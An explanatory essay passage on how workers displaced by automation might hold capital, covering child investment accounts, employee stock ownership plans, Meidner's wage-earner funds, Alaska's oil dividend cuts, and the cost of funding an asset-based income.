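Capital grants give people a lump sum instead. Under a 2025 law, the federal government deposits $1,000 in an investment account for each American child born from 2025 through 2028. If the money grew 5 percent a year after inflation, it would be worth about $2,400 at age 18, or a few weeks' pay. Families can add up to $5,000 a year, so the accounts will be worth most to children whose parents can save. The Economic Policy Institute argued in January 2026 that the accounts, which billionaires have pledged to top up, would widen inequality.

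Employee ownership gives workers a stake in the company that might replace them. Suppose software that costs 20 a day can do the baseline job. Automating raises the employer's profit from 25 to 80 a day, a gain of 55, while the worker's income falls from 75 to 50. A worker who kept a claim to a tenth of that gain would recover 5.50 of the lost 25. Recovering the full 25 would take a claim to about 45 percent of the gain.

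In the United States, some companies set up employee stock ownership plans, which are trusts that hold shares for their workers. About 6,500 of these plans have nearly 15 million participants and over $1.8 trillion in assets, an average of about $120,000 each. Participants in private companies usually vote only on major events such as a merger, so the plans rarely give them a say over automation. Workers can wait up to six years to earn full rights to their shares, and those who leave earlier may forfeit some or all of them. After that, the account belongs to the worker even if the job disappears. Profit sharing, like Samsung's bonus pool, generally ends with the job, so it raises pay without giving workers more to fall back on if they leave or are laid off.

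In the 1970s Rudolf Meidner, an economist at Sweden's main union federation, proposed a plan that would eventually have given workers control of large companies. Each company would have issued new shares worth 20 percent of its profits every year to union-run funds. If profits were 10 percent of a company's value, the funds would have gained about 2 percent of the company a year and owned half of it after 35 years. Workers could then have decided which machines to buy, but would also have lost money on bad decisions.

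### Depending on whoever controls the payments

People who live on income from the state depend on a government instead of an employer. In 2016, when oil revenue fell, Alaska's governor vetoed about half the money for the state's dividend, which cut each person's payment from over $2,000 to $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the veto in 2017. Alaska's constitution protects the money invested in the fund, but legislators decide each year how much to pay out. Losing $1,000 is a nuisance for someone with a salary, but people who lived entirely on such a payment would have little defense against a cut, especially if the government no longer needed their labor.

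One reply is that people should own the assets themselves, because the law protects property better than benefits. The US Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes property, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960) that workers have no property right in future Social Security benefits, so Congress can reduce them. Sweden introduced a weakened version of Meidner's funds in 1984, and a new government abolished them after the 1991 election. This was easy because no individual Swede owned a share of them.

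A weakness of individual ownership is that people can sell their shares. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold their vouchers cheaply, and a small group of investors ended up with much of the country's industry. A government can prevent this by banning sales, much as retirement accounts restrict withdrawals, but then workers can't use the money during a strike or a long job search, when it would give them the most bargaining power.

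An account that paid out its returns and could not be sold would avoid this problem, but it would have to be very large. At a return of 4 percent a year, an income of $1,000 a month requires $300,000 of assets. Providing that for every American adult would take about $80 trillion, which is comparable to the value of the entire US stock market.
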